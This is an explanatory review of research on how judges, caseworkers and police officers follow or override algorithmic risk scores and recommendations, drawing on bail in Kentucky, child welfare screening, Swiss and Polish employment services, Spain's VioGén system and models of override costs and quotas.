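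### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer employed by the court interviewed the defendant, calculated a risk score and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge set bail in a few minutes. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 of these bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The score came from a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, which is reproduced in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article about Albright's research. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two. The officer told the judge only whether the total was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24).

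From June 2011, state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, which in practice could be as short as "flight risk".

After this law took effect, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, while the share of high-risk defendants released this way hardly changed. Judges already had access to the risk level before the law, which suggests that recommendations affect decisions beyond the predictions behind them.

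Albright then compared defendants who scored 13, the top of the moderate range, with those who scored 14. After the law, those who scored 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. The recommendation explains only part of this gap, because defendants who scored 14 were also labeled "high" and more of them had felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, so subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Since 16% of defendants who scored 14 avoided money bail, this is an increase of about 40%.

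The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the change may have come from judges hearing the prediction for the first time. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges were already using risk levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation had an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40%. The 2024 version of the paper gave only the higher figure.

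A simpler test supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, so a judge hardly needed a label to see that they were low-risk. Their chance of avoiding money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Judges still often rejected the recommendation. Even after a rise of 15 points from 31%, they required money from more than half of the people whom the law recommended releasing without it. The legislature's threshold was far more lenient than the judges' own. About 90% of cases qualified for the recommendation, whereas a threshold matching the judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. A recommendation can therefore change decisions substantially even when adherence is low.

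Some judges may have followed this recommendation out of deference to the law, because it came from a legislature, and a software company's advice might have influenced them less. The data from before the law also cover less than three months, so the earlier gap at the threshold is uncertain.

A change in bail decisions does not necessarily reduce incarceration. A brief on Kentucky and Virginia from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms based on risk assessment had little or no effect on incarceration rates in either state, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's result, which concerns whether judges required money bail, because some of the defendants who benefited would otherwise have paid and been released.

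Albright also cites Hausman's study of immigration detention in the United States. Release rates fell by half after the immigration agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. But the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from removing the recommendations.

### Risk scores in two child welfare agencies

Scores without a recommended action have had much less effect on child welfare staff. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a tool in December 2021. The tool predicts the same outcome, on the same 20-point scale, as the Allegheny tool, which Vaithianathan helped develop. The screen also shows a colour from green to red and one of five labels from "very low" to "very high".

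Teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers met for an hour, some in the morning and others in the afternoon, to decide which reports to screen in. Because of a technical limitation, the score could be shown only in morning meetings. The county told supervisors to treat the score as additional information and otherwise deliberate as before.

Haim and Vaithianathan report that the tool made teams less likely to screen in low-risk reports, and more likely to choose an informal assessment over a formal investigation when they did screen one in. In the regression with the most controls, the screening-in rate was about nine percentage points lower with the tool for reports labelled "low" or "medium", and two to four points lower for the rest, though the differences between categories were only weakly significant. The effects were strongest in the early months and then faded, even as teams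 seemed to consult the tool more. Staff may have learned from the tool or learned to disregard it, or its predictions may have become less accurate. Even small changes in screening could matter to children. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a randomized trial by Grimon and Mills, in a similar setting, in which a tool reduced hospital-reported injuries.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes about 130,000 observations, but the main regressions use 6,845. It also describes a comparison of how morning and afternoon decisions changed once the tool was introduced. According to the limitations section, that comparison was impossible because unreliable timestamps prevented the researchers from telling morning from afternoon meetings throughout the period. After the tool's introduction, morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although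 the average risk score was the same. The tool does not obviously explain this gap, which runs in the opposite direction to its reported effect.

The county deliberately attached no recommended action to any colour or label, but staff might still have read "very high" as advice to investigate. To test this, Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just above and just below each boundary between categories. Crossing from "high" to "very high", which turned the screen from orange to red, increased screening in and formal investigations. Crossing from "very low" to "low" unexpectedly reduced screening in, and the other two boundaries made no detectable difference.

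Recordings from Douglas County, Colorado, show how staff talk about such scores. The county randomly assigned screening teams to see or not see the score from a similar tool. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams from both groups discussed 207 reports, spending an average of about 12 minutes on each. Teams with access to the score were instructed to discuss the case and reach an initial view before looking at it.

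If the score matched the team's view, the team said it "sounds about right" and moved on. The researchers never saw anyone question a score that matched their own view. Teams ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores useless, because the team had to either screen the report in or dismiss it. The display also showed how often children with each score were later removed from home: less than 5% for scores below 9, and 35% for a score of 20. A team could have used these percentages to choose a threshold, but the caseworkers discussed only the scores.

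When a score surprised caseworkers, they explained it away by saying that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context. Some of these objections were sound, because the tool used no information from the current report. One caseworker, who wanted to investigate a child's injury, pointed out that the score would probably have been 1 if the family had had no history. Other objections were less obviously sound. One team dismissed a report of suspected neglect despite a score of 19, partly because the child had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school.

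Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports on which the score changed the decision, both times from dismissal to some form of follow-up. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider cuts that might have been scratches. The other concerned alleged sexual abuse of a child who already had an open report. After seeing a score of 20, the team contacted the colleagues handling that report and proposed a joint investigation. Across the transcripts, scores and decisions had no statistically significant association. This suggests that teams were basing decisions on factors other than those used to calculate the score, though it doesn't measure influence directly, since staff and a tool can agree without either affecting the other.

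The caseworkers knew they were being filmed, and the tool was new to them. Still, the transcripts show that they were happy to use it when it agreed with their own judgment, and there is little sign of either automation bias or principled resistance to the tool.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. A later experiment, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), tested retired police officers and members of the public. Explanations that combined text with visuals made the officers trust the system more but did not improve their decisions.

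Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for automation bias in three survey experiments in the Netherlands, two with citizens (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, though they could still have trusted both too much. In the second experiment, citizens were more likely to follow advice that fitted an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made them more alert to discrimination.

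### Why the effects differ

| | Kentucky | Western county | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff received | A recommended action set by state law | A score, colour and label | A score and removal rates |
| When they received it | On the phone, before deciding | During the meeting | After reaching an initial view |
| Who decided | One judge, in a few minutes | A team, with about 15 minutes per report at most | A team, in about 12 minutes |
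| Change in decisions | 30% to 40% more lenient decisions near the threshold | Small, mainly for lower-risk reports, and fading | Two changed decisions in the transcripts |

The three places differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. The form of the advice probably mattered a good deal. A caseworker who sees a score of 12 has to decide what action it calls for, and the Douglas County teams often gave up trying to decide. Kentucky judges who heard the recommendation did not have to work this out.

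Timing probably mattered too, because the Douglas County team already had a view to defend when it saw the score. Green reported evidence that people use algorithms better if they make a provisional decision first. This protects them from being swayed by a bad score but also makes it easier to dismiss a good one.

Haim and Vaithianathan describe a dilemma for agencies. If staff are free to use a tool as they like, it may change very little. The obvious way to make it matter is to build it into a policy or rule, but that reduces the discretion the agency meant to preserve. Kentucky's law took a middle course. It put the recommendation into a rule but let judges depart from it with a couple of words, and it also gave them someone else to blame for their decisions.

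### The personal cost of disagreeing

Judges who set bail can be criticized when a defendant they release commits a crime, but rarely for jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, because nobody finds out about that mistake. Albright argues that a lenient recommendation makes leniency safer for the judge because it shifts some of the blame for a bad outcome to the legislature. Judges in New York have similarly pointed to the law, telling courtrooms that they were releasing people only because it forced them to.

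The same reasoning suggests that ignoring a harsh recommendation is dangerous for the official who does it. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a deadly crime, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this idea mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, an official has some information that the algorithm lacks and cares about the same harms as the agency, but also suffers a personal penalty for mistakes made against the recommendation. The penalty could be an audit, public criticism, or simply the feeling that a mistake is worse after a warning.

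Under the earlier threshold formula, fear of blame lowers the probability at which a screener will investigate. For an agency that considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold was 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose the tool recommends an investigation, and the screener also expects personal trouble ten times as bad as a false alarm if they dismiss the report and the case proves serious. The screener's own threshold is then 1 / (1 + 9 + 10), or 5%. The flagged family whose grandmother had moved in had a probability of about 7%, so the screener should dismiss that report by the agency's standard, but one who fears the blame will investigate it.

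In this example, what the screener learned on the phone does not affect the decision, even though the screener understands the score and does not trust it too much. Better training in statistics would therefore not help. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the recommendation tends to do more damage in hard cases, because an official who is certain of the answer does not fear making a mistake. In some settings, staff would make better decisions without a recommendation.

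One proposal is for an agency to issue recommendations less often if staff are afraid to reject them. The agency could also let the algorithm return "don't know" when it has little useful to offer, or withhold the risk score in borderline cases. Officials would lose some information but remain free to use their own. Allegheny County's software already withholds a recommendation for middling scores, though the screener may treat the score itself as a hint.

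Whether a recommendation's pull does harm depends on how officials would decide without it. In McLaughlin and Spiess's basic model, the official and the agency otherwise want the same thing, so any extra pull makes decisions worse. But if Kentucky's judges were too cautious because only lenient mistakes were visible, a recommendation that reduced the blame for leniency may have brought their decisions closer to what the legislature wanted.

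Some evidence on whether judges fear blame comes from elections outside Kentucky. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. Fear of being blamed for ignoring a recommendation could explain this, but so could a wish to look tough before an election.

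### When a forecast exposes the caseworker

In these examples, following the software's recommendation protects the official. A forecast that recommends nothing can leave the official more exposed, because a supervisor can compare the official's results with it.

*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses an experiment in the public employment service of the Swiss canton of Fribourg, using data on 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers from October 2013 to February 2014. After first meeting each jobseeker, the caseworker answered a questionnaire and estimated how long the person would take to find work. An algorithm also forecast this, and the caseworker saw its forecast for a randomly chosen half of the jobseekers. The aim was to identify early which people were at risk of long-term unemployment and give them more help.

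When the caseworkers saw a forecast of 90 days or less, they became more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. This effect weakened as the forecast lengthened. Sanctions, places on training and support programmes, and the number of applications that caseworkers required stayed much the same.

The jobseekers whom the algorithm expected to find work quickly did benefit. They became willing to accept somewhat lower pay and left unemployment sooner, and their earnings over the following two years were no worse. But the service had introduced the algorithm to help those who would struggle to find work.

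When caseworkers saw no forecast, they did not hold more early meetings with the people they themselves expected to find work soon. This counts against cream-skimming, or concentrating on easy cases to make one's results look good, as an explanation, because caseworkers with that habit should have favoured easy cases with or without the algorithm.

Arni and Körtner therefore propose a model based on blame:

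1. A supervisor can see how long a jobseeker stayed unemployed, but cannot easily tell whether a long spell reflects a difficult case or a lazy caseworker.
2. A forecast supplies a benchmark. If the algorithm predicted 80 days and the person is still unemployed after 150, the caseworker can no longer put it all down to a difficult case.
3. The caseworker can shorten the expected spell by making more effort, but effort is costly.
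4. The caseworker therefore works hardest on cases that look likely to miss the benchmark but could still meet it.

If a caseworker expects a spell of *b* days after seeing a forecast of *p* days, effort has to shorten the spell by a share of at least 1 − *p*/*b* to meet the benchmark. (The full model also lets the supervisor allow some leeway.) A caseworker who expects 100 days needs no extra effort to meet a forecast of 120 days, but has to cut the spell by 20% to meet a forecast of 80. A caseworker who expects 300 days would have to cut it by 73% to meet the forecast of 80. That is probably out of reach, so trying harder would do little to avoid the blame.

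Luck also affects how long people stay unemployed, so in a second version of the model, effort only improves the odds of meeting the benchmark. It improves them most when the expected spell is close to the benchmark. The model therefore predicts the most extra effort when both the algorithm and the caseworker expect a short spell, and Arni and Körtner found the largest increase in meetings in these cases.

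The forecasts had these effects despite having almost no predictive value. They explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were actually unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. In the 1,174 cases with a second estimate about three months later, caseworkers who had seen the forecast had revised their views only slightly more than those who had not, although by then both groups had learned a good deal from the jobseekers themselves. As in Kentucky, behaviour changed more than new information about the case can easily explain.

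The blame explanation fits these results, but it assumes that supervisors looked at the forecasts when judging caseworkers. Supervisors often applied pressure informally. In an earlier survey, 23% of Swiss caseworkers had written targets linked to their office's performance index, and another 57% had supervisors who discussed the measures without setting formal targets. Arni and Körtner also had no data on whom caseworkers thought an extra meeting would help. Some may have thought it would get a person with a short forecast into work. Hiding the forecasts from some supervisors would help distinguish the two explanations, but the Fribourg experiment varied only what the caseworkers saw.

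## Whether staff can depart from a recommendation in practice

Kentucky's judges could reject a bail recommendation with two words, and often did. Staff in Polish job centres also had the right to reject their software's recommendations, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022) that they did so in fewer than 4% of cases. Polish staff may have agreed with their software more often than the judges did with theirs, but rejecting a recommendation was also harder for them.

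### Profiling jobseekers in Poland

From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Profile I was for people likely to find work quickly. Profile II, which received most of the resources, was for people who needed training or other support. Profile III was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice it offered them very little. Software calculated the profile from 24 answers, eight from the person's registration and 16 from an interview with a caseworker. The caseworker could accept or change the profile, but only a change required a justification.

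AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the system's troubles, cites early statistics showing that staff overrode just under 1 in 100 results. It attributes this mostly to lack of time, but also to fear of trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. In many offices the computer in effect decided, while in others staff treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment.

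A caseworker also needs grounds for rejecting a recommendation. The labour ministry kept the scoring rules secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained them after a court case. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that interviews often took place in open-plan or shared offices, although the law required privacy. People are less likely to mention an addiction or a criminal record when strangers can hear, and a caseworker who doesn't know about these things has no reason to question the profile.

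Refusing a recommendation sometimes created extra work. Staff who moved someone from profile III to profile II had to write a justification and then take on more meetings, because they saw people in profile III as rarely as twice a year but people in profile II as often as once a week. One counsellor described not having to look after the profile III group as a "big plus".

Staff were evidently also willing to depart from a recommendation when their managers encouraged it. In exceptional cases, the law let job centres give people in profile I services reserved for profile II. One senior manager told staff to use this exception for motivated clients, because placing them in work raised the office's success rate and brought in bonuses.

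Most research on why people defer to software has looked at the limits of human reasoning. *How context matters* (2025), another study of Polish profiling, finds that policy, office organisation, staff professionalism and the technology also affect whether caseworkers can oversee a system. The caseworkers were short of time and had no private room, and training them to resist automation bias would not have changed that.

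In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool could use. According to *Profiling help for an unemployed person*, profiling had become a routine procedure by the time the authorities abolished it in June 2019.

### Police risk levels in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, the police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk of further violence. Officers made more than 7.1 million of these assessments between 2007 and January 2025, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the interior ministry's rules for the current version. An officer fills in a form, and the software assigns a risk level of low, medium, high or extreme, each with compulsory protective measures.

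The officer can raise the level because of signs of danger that the form does not cover, but cannot lower it. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues describe the same restriction in an earlier version. The restriction makes sense if a missed danger could end in a death and a false alarm mainly takes up police time. But it also means that an officer who learns something reassuring that the form does not ask about has to leave the level where it is. The next scheduled assessment comes within seven days for a high-risk case and within 30 days for a medium-risk case, and the officer cannot lower the software's result then either.

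Raising the risk level has practical limits too. The officer must complete the assessment before the woman leaves the police station. If the higher level requires measures, such as patrols, that need more staff than the officer can assign, the officer has to alert someone with the authority to provide them.

The best-known figure on overrides is that the risk assigned by VioGén stayed unchanged 95% of the time. It appears in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, which took it from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. The figure is therefore about a decade older than VioGén-2, the platform that the police have used since October 2024, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). New rules for officers replaced the 2019 rules in mid-2025.

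In its audit, Eticas concludes that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and delegate their judgement to the system. It also misreports the share of scores left unchanged, 95%, as the share of officers who leave the score alone. If every officer raised one score in 20, 95% of scores would stand even though every officer had changed some. The interior ministry dismissed the audit for relying on only 31 interviews, elDiario.es reported, but the 95% figure did not come from those interviews.

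*Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina, 2026) reviews 21 studies and concludes that automation curtails discretion most in employment services and least in policing. That conclusion is open to doubt, because only one of the studies concerned policing and the Spanish rules for VioGén show that a police system can be quite restrictive.

### What a low override rate can show

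Staff who rarely override a system may be deferring to it, or they may agree with it. Suppose staff in two offices override 4% of the recommendations they see. An experimenter then hides the recommendation in a random half of cases, while the software still records it. When staff can't see the recommendation, their choices match it 95% of the time in the first office and 75% in the second. Showing the recommendation therefore raises agreement by one percentage point in the first office and 21 points in the second.

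Agencies can run such comparisons, since Fribourg's employment service and Douglas County's child welfare office both withheld predictions at random. If hiding a risk level would be too dangerous, as it might be for VioGén, staff could instead record a provisional decision before seeing it. This test is less reliable because people may stick to an answer they have already written down.

Staff may have learned something useful from the recommendation, so even the 21-point difference would not prove blind deference. The agency could check for deference by looking at cases in which the recommendation was plainly wrong, for instance because of a data error. Staff who use the software thoughtfully should reject many of these recommendations, while staff who defer to it will accept them about as often as other recommendations.

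The Polish override rates alone are not enough to make this comparison. Some agreement was likely in any case because the categories were so uneven. According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, 65% of jobseekers were in profile II, so a caseworker who put everyone there without reading their answers would have matched the software about 65% of the time.

Other Polish evidence suggests that staff followed the profiles without much confidence in them. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Given these responses, it is hard to believe that staff accepted more than 96% of profiles because they found them helpful. Still, an office might also call a tool useless because it only confirms what staff already know.

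A low override rate can also hide discretion that staff use before the recommendation appears. The Polish questionnaire listed 22 possible obstacles to finding work, but not homelessness. A counsellor might tick "too much competition" for someone employers rejected for having no address. That choice affected the score, but the statistics showed no override if the counsellor accepted the result. Staff also said they made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

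Similarly, Spanish officers can fill in the first risk form as many times as necessary within 72 hours, before sending the case to court, and only the last version goes into the file. The rules present this as a way to replace "don't know" answers with facts, which is a good reason to allow it. But an officer who thought the risk level too high could also reconsider a doubtful answer and get a lower level without a formal override.

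Override rates are also hard to compare between systems that estimate different things. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) describes RisCanvi, which Catalonia's prisons use to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending and of other dangerous behaviour. Staff could accept one estimate and reject another for the same prisoner. A single override rate would have to count that case as either an override or an acceptance, and it would not be comparable with a rate from VioGén, where officers can change the risk level in only one direction.

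### Software that narrows the choices

An agency can restrict its staff without taking away their right to override recommendations. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement did this when it removed "release" from the recommendations that its detention risk tool could make. Officers could previously release a low-risk person by accepting the tool's recommendation, but after the change they had to override it to make the same decision, even if their view of the case had not changed.

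In *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, Talbert (2026) argues that software can narrow decisions even when it recommends nothing. The example is eCAT, a program that the US Social Security Administration requires its examiners to use when they first decide a claim for disability benefits. Regulations set out five steps for deciding a claim. The program takes the examiner through them on a series of screens, with required fields and limited options at each stage. It then produces a standard explanation of the decision, which judges read if the claimant appeals.

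The examiner makes the decision, so there is no recommendation to reject and no override rate to calculate. But if the program has no place to enter a line of reasoning that the law permits, the examiner will struggle to use it, and it will be missing from the official explanation. A judge reading the file could not tell whether the examiner had considered the argument and found it weak or had never been able to enter it.

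Talbert's main evidence is that version 9.0 of the program stopped examiners from inadvertently basing a decision on the agency's medical-vocational rule 204.00, although the regulation stayed the same. This shows that the agency can change how examiners apply a regulation by reconfiguring software. It is weaker evidence that the program blocks legitimate reasoning, because the word "inadvertently" suggests that the agency was preventing a mistake. Talbert gives no figures on how many claims came out differently, and accepts that the immigration example is stronger because there the agency removed an outcome altogether.

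The Polish list of obstacles had much the same effect as a missing field in eCAT. A caseworker who knew that a person was homeless could act on this, but could not record it as the obstacle to work. Agencies could reduce this problem by adding a free-text field and reading what staff write in it. If many caseworkers typed "homeless", the agency should add that option to the list. Talbert recommends that agencies disclose which options and sequences their mandatory systems impose, and consider public consultation before changes that substantially affect outcomes.

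### Charging for overrides and rationing them

Many agencies want staff to be able to override recommendations, but not carelessly. A common solution is to require written reasons, which makes each override take more work.

In the earlier child welfare example, a missed case was nine times as bad as a false alarm, so screeners should investigate when the probability *p* that a report is serious is above 10%. Suppose that writing up an override bothers a screener three tenths as much as a false alarm would. If the tool recommends an investigation, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, dismissing the report has an expected loss of 9*p* + 0.3, compared with 1 − *p* for investigating. The screener will dismiss it only if *p* is below 7%. If the tool recommends dismissal, the screener will investigate only if *p* is above 13%.

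When the probability is between 7% and 13%, the screener follows the tool's recommendation to avoid the paperwork an override requires. The family whose grandmother had moved in had a probability of 7.3%, so the paperwork is just enough to cause an investigation that the agency's own standard does not justify. Fear of blame discourages overrides that might turn out badly, but paperwork also discourages overrides that are certain to be right.

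If overriding the tool is only a small burden, the damage is limited, because the screener gives up only overrides with an expected benefit smaller than that burden. These are the close calls, where either choice is defensible. But if overriding the tool bothers the screener as much as a false alarm would, the screener will never dismiss a report that the tool recommends investigating, however reassuring the phone call was.

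Written reasons can also help the agency learn what its software is missing, if they are informative. Kentucky's judges could write "flight risk", which took almost no effort and gave the legislature very little information. An agency could remove the bias towards acceptance by requiring a reason for every decision, including those that follow the recommendation. That would take more staff time, and busy staff might well start pasting in the same sentence.

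Requiring a supervisor's approval for overrides adds a second opinion, but staff who disagree with the software must then say so to a supervisor and wait for a decision. The requirement need not make overrides rare, since Allegheny County's supervisors regularly override the hotline tool. It would probably have discouraged Polish caseworkers more, because some of them already feared their supervisors' reaction.

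A stricter option is to allow staff a fixed number of overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model how a caseworker should use them. In their model, a rule gives each scarce housing place to the neediest household, but sometimes another household would benefit more. The caseworker should override the rule only when the gain from doing so is at least as large as the expected value of saving the override for later.

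For example, suppose that a caseworker has one override for two decisions, and that the rule picks the wrong household half the time. When it does, the gain from overriding averages 10. At the first decision, the value of saving the override is half of 10, or 5. The best strategy then depends on how much the gains vary:

| | Similar gains | Uneven gains |
|---|---|---|
| Gain when the rule is wrong (equally likely) | 9 or 11 | 2 or 18 |
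| Best choice at the first decision | Override for either gain | Override for 18, save for 2 |
| Expected total gain with one override | 7.5 | 8.25 |
| Expected total gain with no limit | 10 | 10 |

Multiplying all the gains by 100 would not change the best choices, because the value of saving the override would rise by the same factor. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for any number of decisions and overrides and for a wide class of distributions. The best choices depend on the shape of the distribution. If a few cases matter enormously, as when a housing place prevents an immediate danger, the caseworker should be more willing to save the override. In their two-decision simulations, the caseworker uses the override at the first decision about a third of the time when gains are fairly similar, but less than 1% of the time when they are extremely uneven. They suggest that software should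 point out cases that deserve attention and also help caseworkers judge the value of waiting.

The model shows how to use an allowance of overrides but gives no reason to impose one. It assumes that the caseworker knows exactly how much each override would help, so any limit that prevents an override they would otherwise make leaves people worse off. A limit could be useful if staff often override wrongly, because they would have to save overrides for the cases in which they feel surest. The benefit depends on how well their confidence predicts whether they are right.

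Pokharel and colleagues also examine records from 2008 to 2014 from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers had no algorithm and no allowance. The researchers used a simple decision tree to reconstruct the caseworkers' usual rule for choosing between emergency shelter and transitional housing, then counted placements that departed from it as overrides. The odds that caseworkers would send someone to a shelter when the rule pointed to transitional housing were about 5% lower for each additional household that had left transitional housing in the previous week. The odds of any departure from the rule were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

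The first result suggests that staff make exceptions more readily when there is room for them, which is plausible, but the model isn't needed to explain it. The Monday result could mean that staff use their discretion early in the week, as the model predicts when gains are similar, or that harder cases build up over the weekend. Neither result shows what would happen if managers told staff they had five overrides a month.

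In England, such a quota might breach the rule against fettering discretion, because a caseworker who had used all five overrides by the 20th could not make an exception for the next applicant, however strong the case.

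## Whether overrides make decisions more accurate

Charging staff for overrides, or rationing them, makes sense only if staff often override wrongly. In the earlier example, the agency's tool flags 1,250 of 10,000 reports, of which 300 are serious. Suppose staff dismiss 250 of the flagged reports and investigate the other 1,000.

If staff picked the 250 at random, they would miss 60 serious cases, and 24% of the reports they investigated would be serious, the same share as before. If they picked well, so that only 15 of the dismissed reports were serious, the share would rise to 28.5%. But a rise in this share doesn't guarantee that the overrides helped. The table below adds two possibilities in between and counts a missed serious case as nine times as bad as a false alarm, as the agency does.

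| Who picks the 250 reports to dismiss | Serious cases missed | False alarms avoided | Share of investigated reports that are serious | Net benefit, counted in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with good information | 15 | 235 | 28.5% | +100 |
| The tool, dropping its lowest-scoring flags | 30 | 220 | 27% | −50 |
| Staff with poor information | 40 | 210 | 26% | −150 |
| Chance | 60 | 190 | 24% | −350 |

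An override is useful if it is expected to do less harm than following the recommendation. Here, dismissals are useful on average when fewer than 10% of the dismissed reports are serious, or fewer than 25 of the 250. The staff with poor information chose better than chance, but their overrides still did more harm than good.

They also did worse than the tool would have done by dropping 250 flags itself. That comparison separates two reasons for overriding. Staff may want fewer investigations than the agency does, which the agency could achieve by raising the threshold. Or they may think the tool has ranked the families wrongly, and then the question is whether their ranking is better than the tool's.

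An agency can seldom fill in such a table because of the selective labels problem, which also affects research on bail.

### How bail judges compare with the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime.

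The method has four steps:

1. Hold the release rate fixed. A judge who releases 80% of defendants is compared with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. If the judge agrees with the algorithm's ranking and merely prefers a different threshold, the two will have the same misconduct rate.
2. Estimate what that lowest-scoring 80% would have done if the court had released all of them. Some judges jailed more of this group than others, but the court assigned cases almost at random within each shift, so every judge saw a similar mix of people. The researchers plot each judge's release rate in the group against the misconduct rate among those released, then extend a line through the points to a release rate of 100%. If misconduct were 12% for judges who released 80% of the group and 13% for those who released 90%, the line would reach 14%.
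3. Repeat this for other release rates, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every level of leniency found among the judges.
4. Subtract the algorithm's rate from each judge's own. A positive difference means that the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate. The researchers then adjust for luck before counting how many judges did better or worse.

Without the random assignment, the same data would be compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

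Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also report the 90% figure in their 2025 article. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though the margin of error on that figure is wide.

They estimate that releasing every defendant would raise the number who commit misconduct from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants, in exchange for jailing nobody before trial. The judges released only 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If everyone were released, the estimated rate would fall to 14.7%, even though more people would commit misconduct. The lower rate suggests that the judges were jailing many of the wrong people.

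To test whether the judges were pursuing other aims, the researchers repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, only new crimes and only violent crimes, and found similar results. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse. When they grouped defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. As in the study by Kleinberg and colleagues, these checks leave out concern for a defendant's job or children, but the law in this city did not allow judges to consider such things for their own sake.

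### What the better judges did differently

A single judge's record is too noisy to show reliably whether that judge beat the algorithm, so Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges into two groups by likely performance. The stronger group contains everyone with less than a 90% estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm, so it probably includes some judges who did not beat it. The stronger group's overall misconduct rate was still 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it.

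Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it used. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference to which group someone was in, but former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

The groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The researchers built a model to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The stronger judges did better than their model, and the weaker ones did worse than theirs. Goldberg's clinicians were all less accurate than formulas that imitated them, so the stronger judges are an exception to the pattern Grove and Meehl described.

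Weaker judges were more reluctant to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They also overreacted to unrelated events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, weaker judges released other defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over the next four shifts, whereas stronger judges hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones attached more to race.

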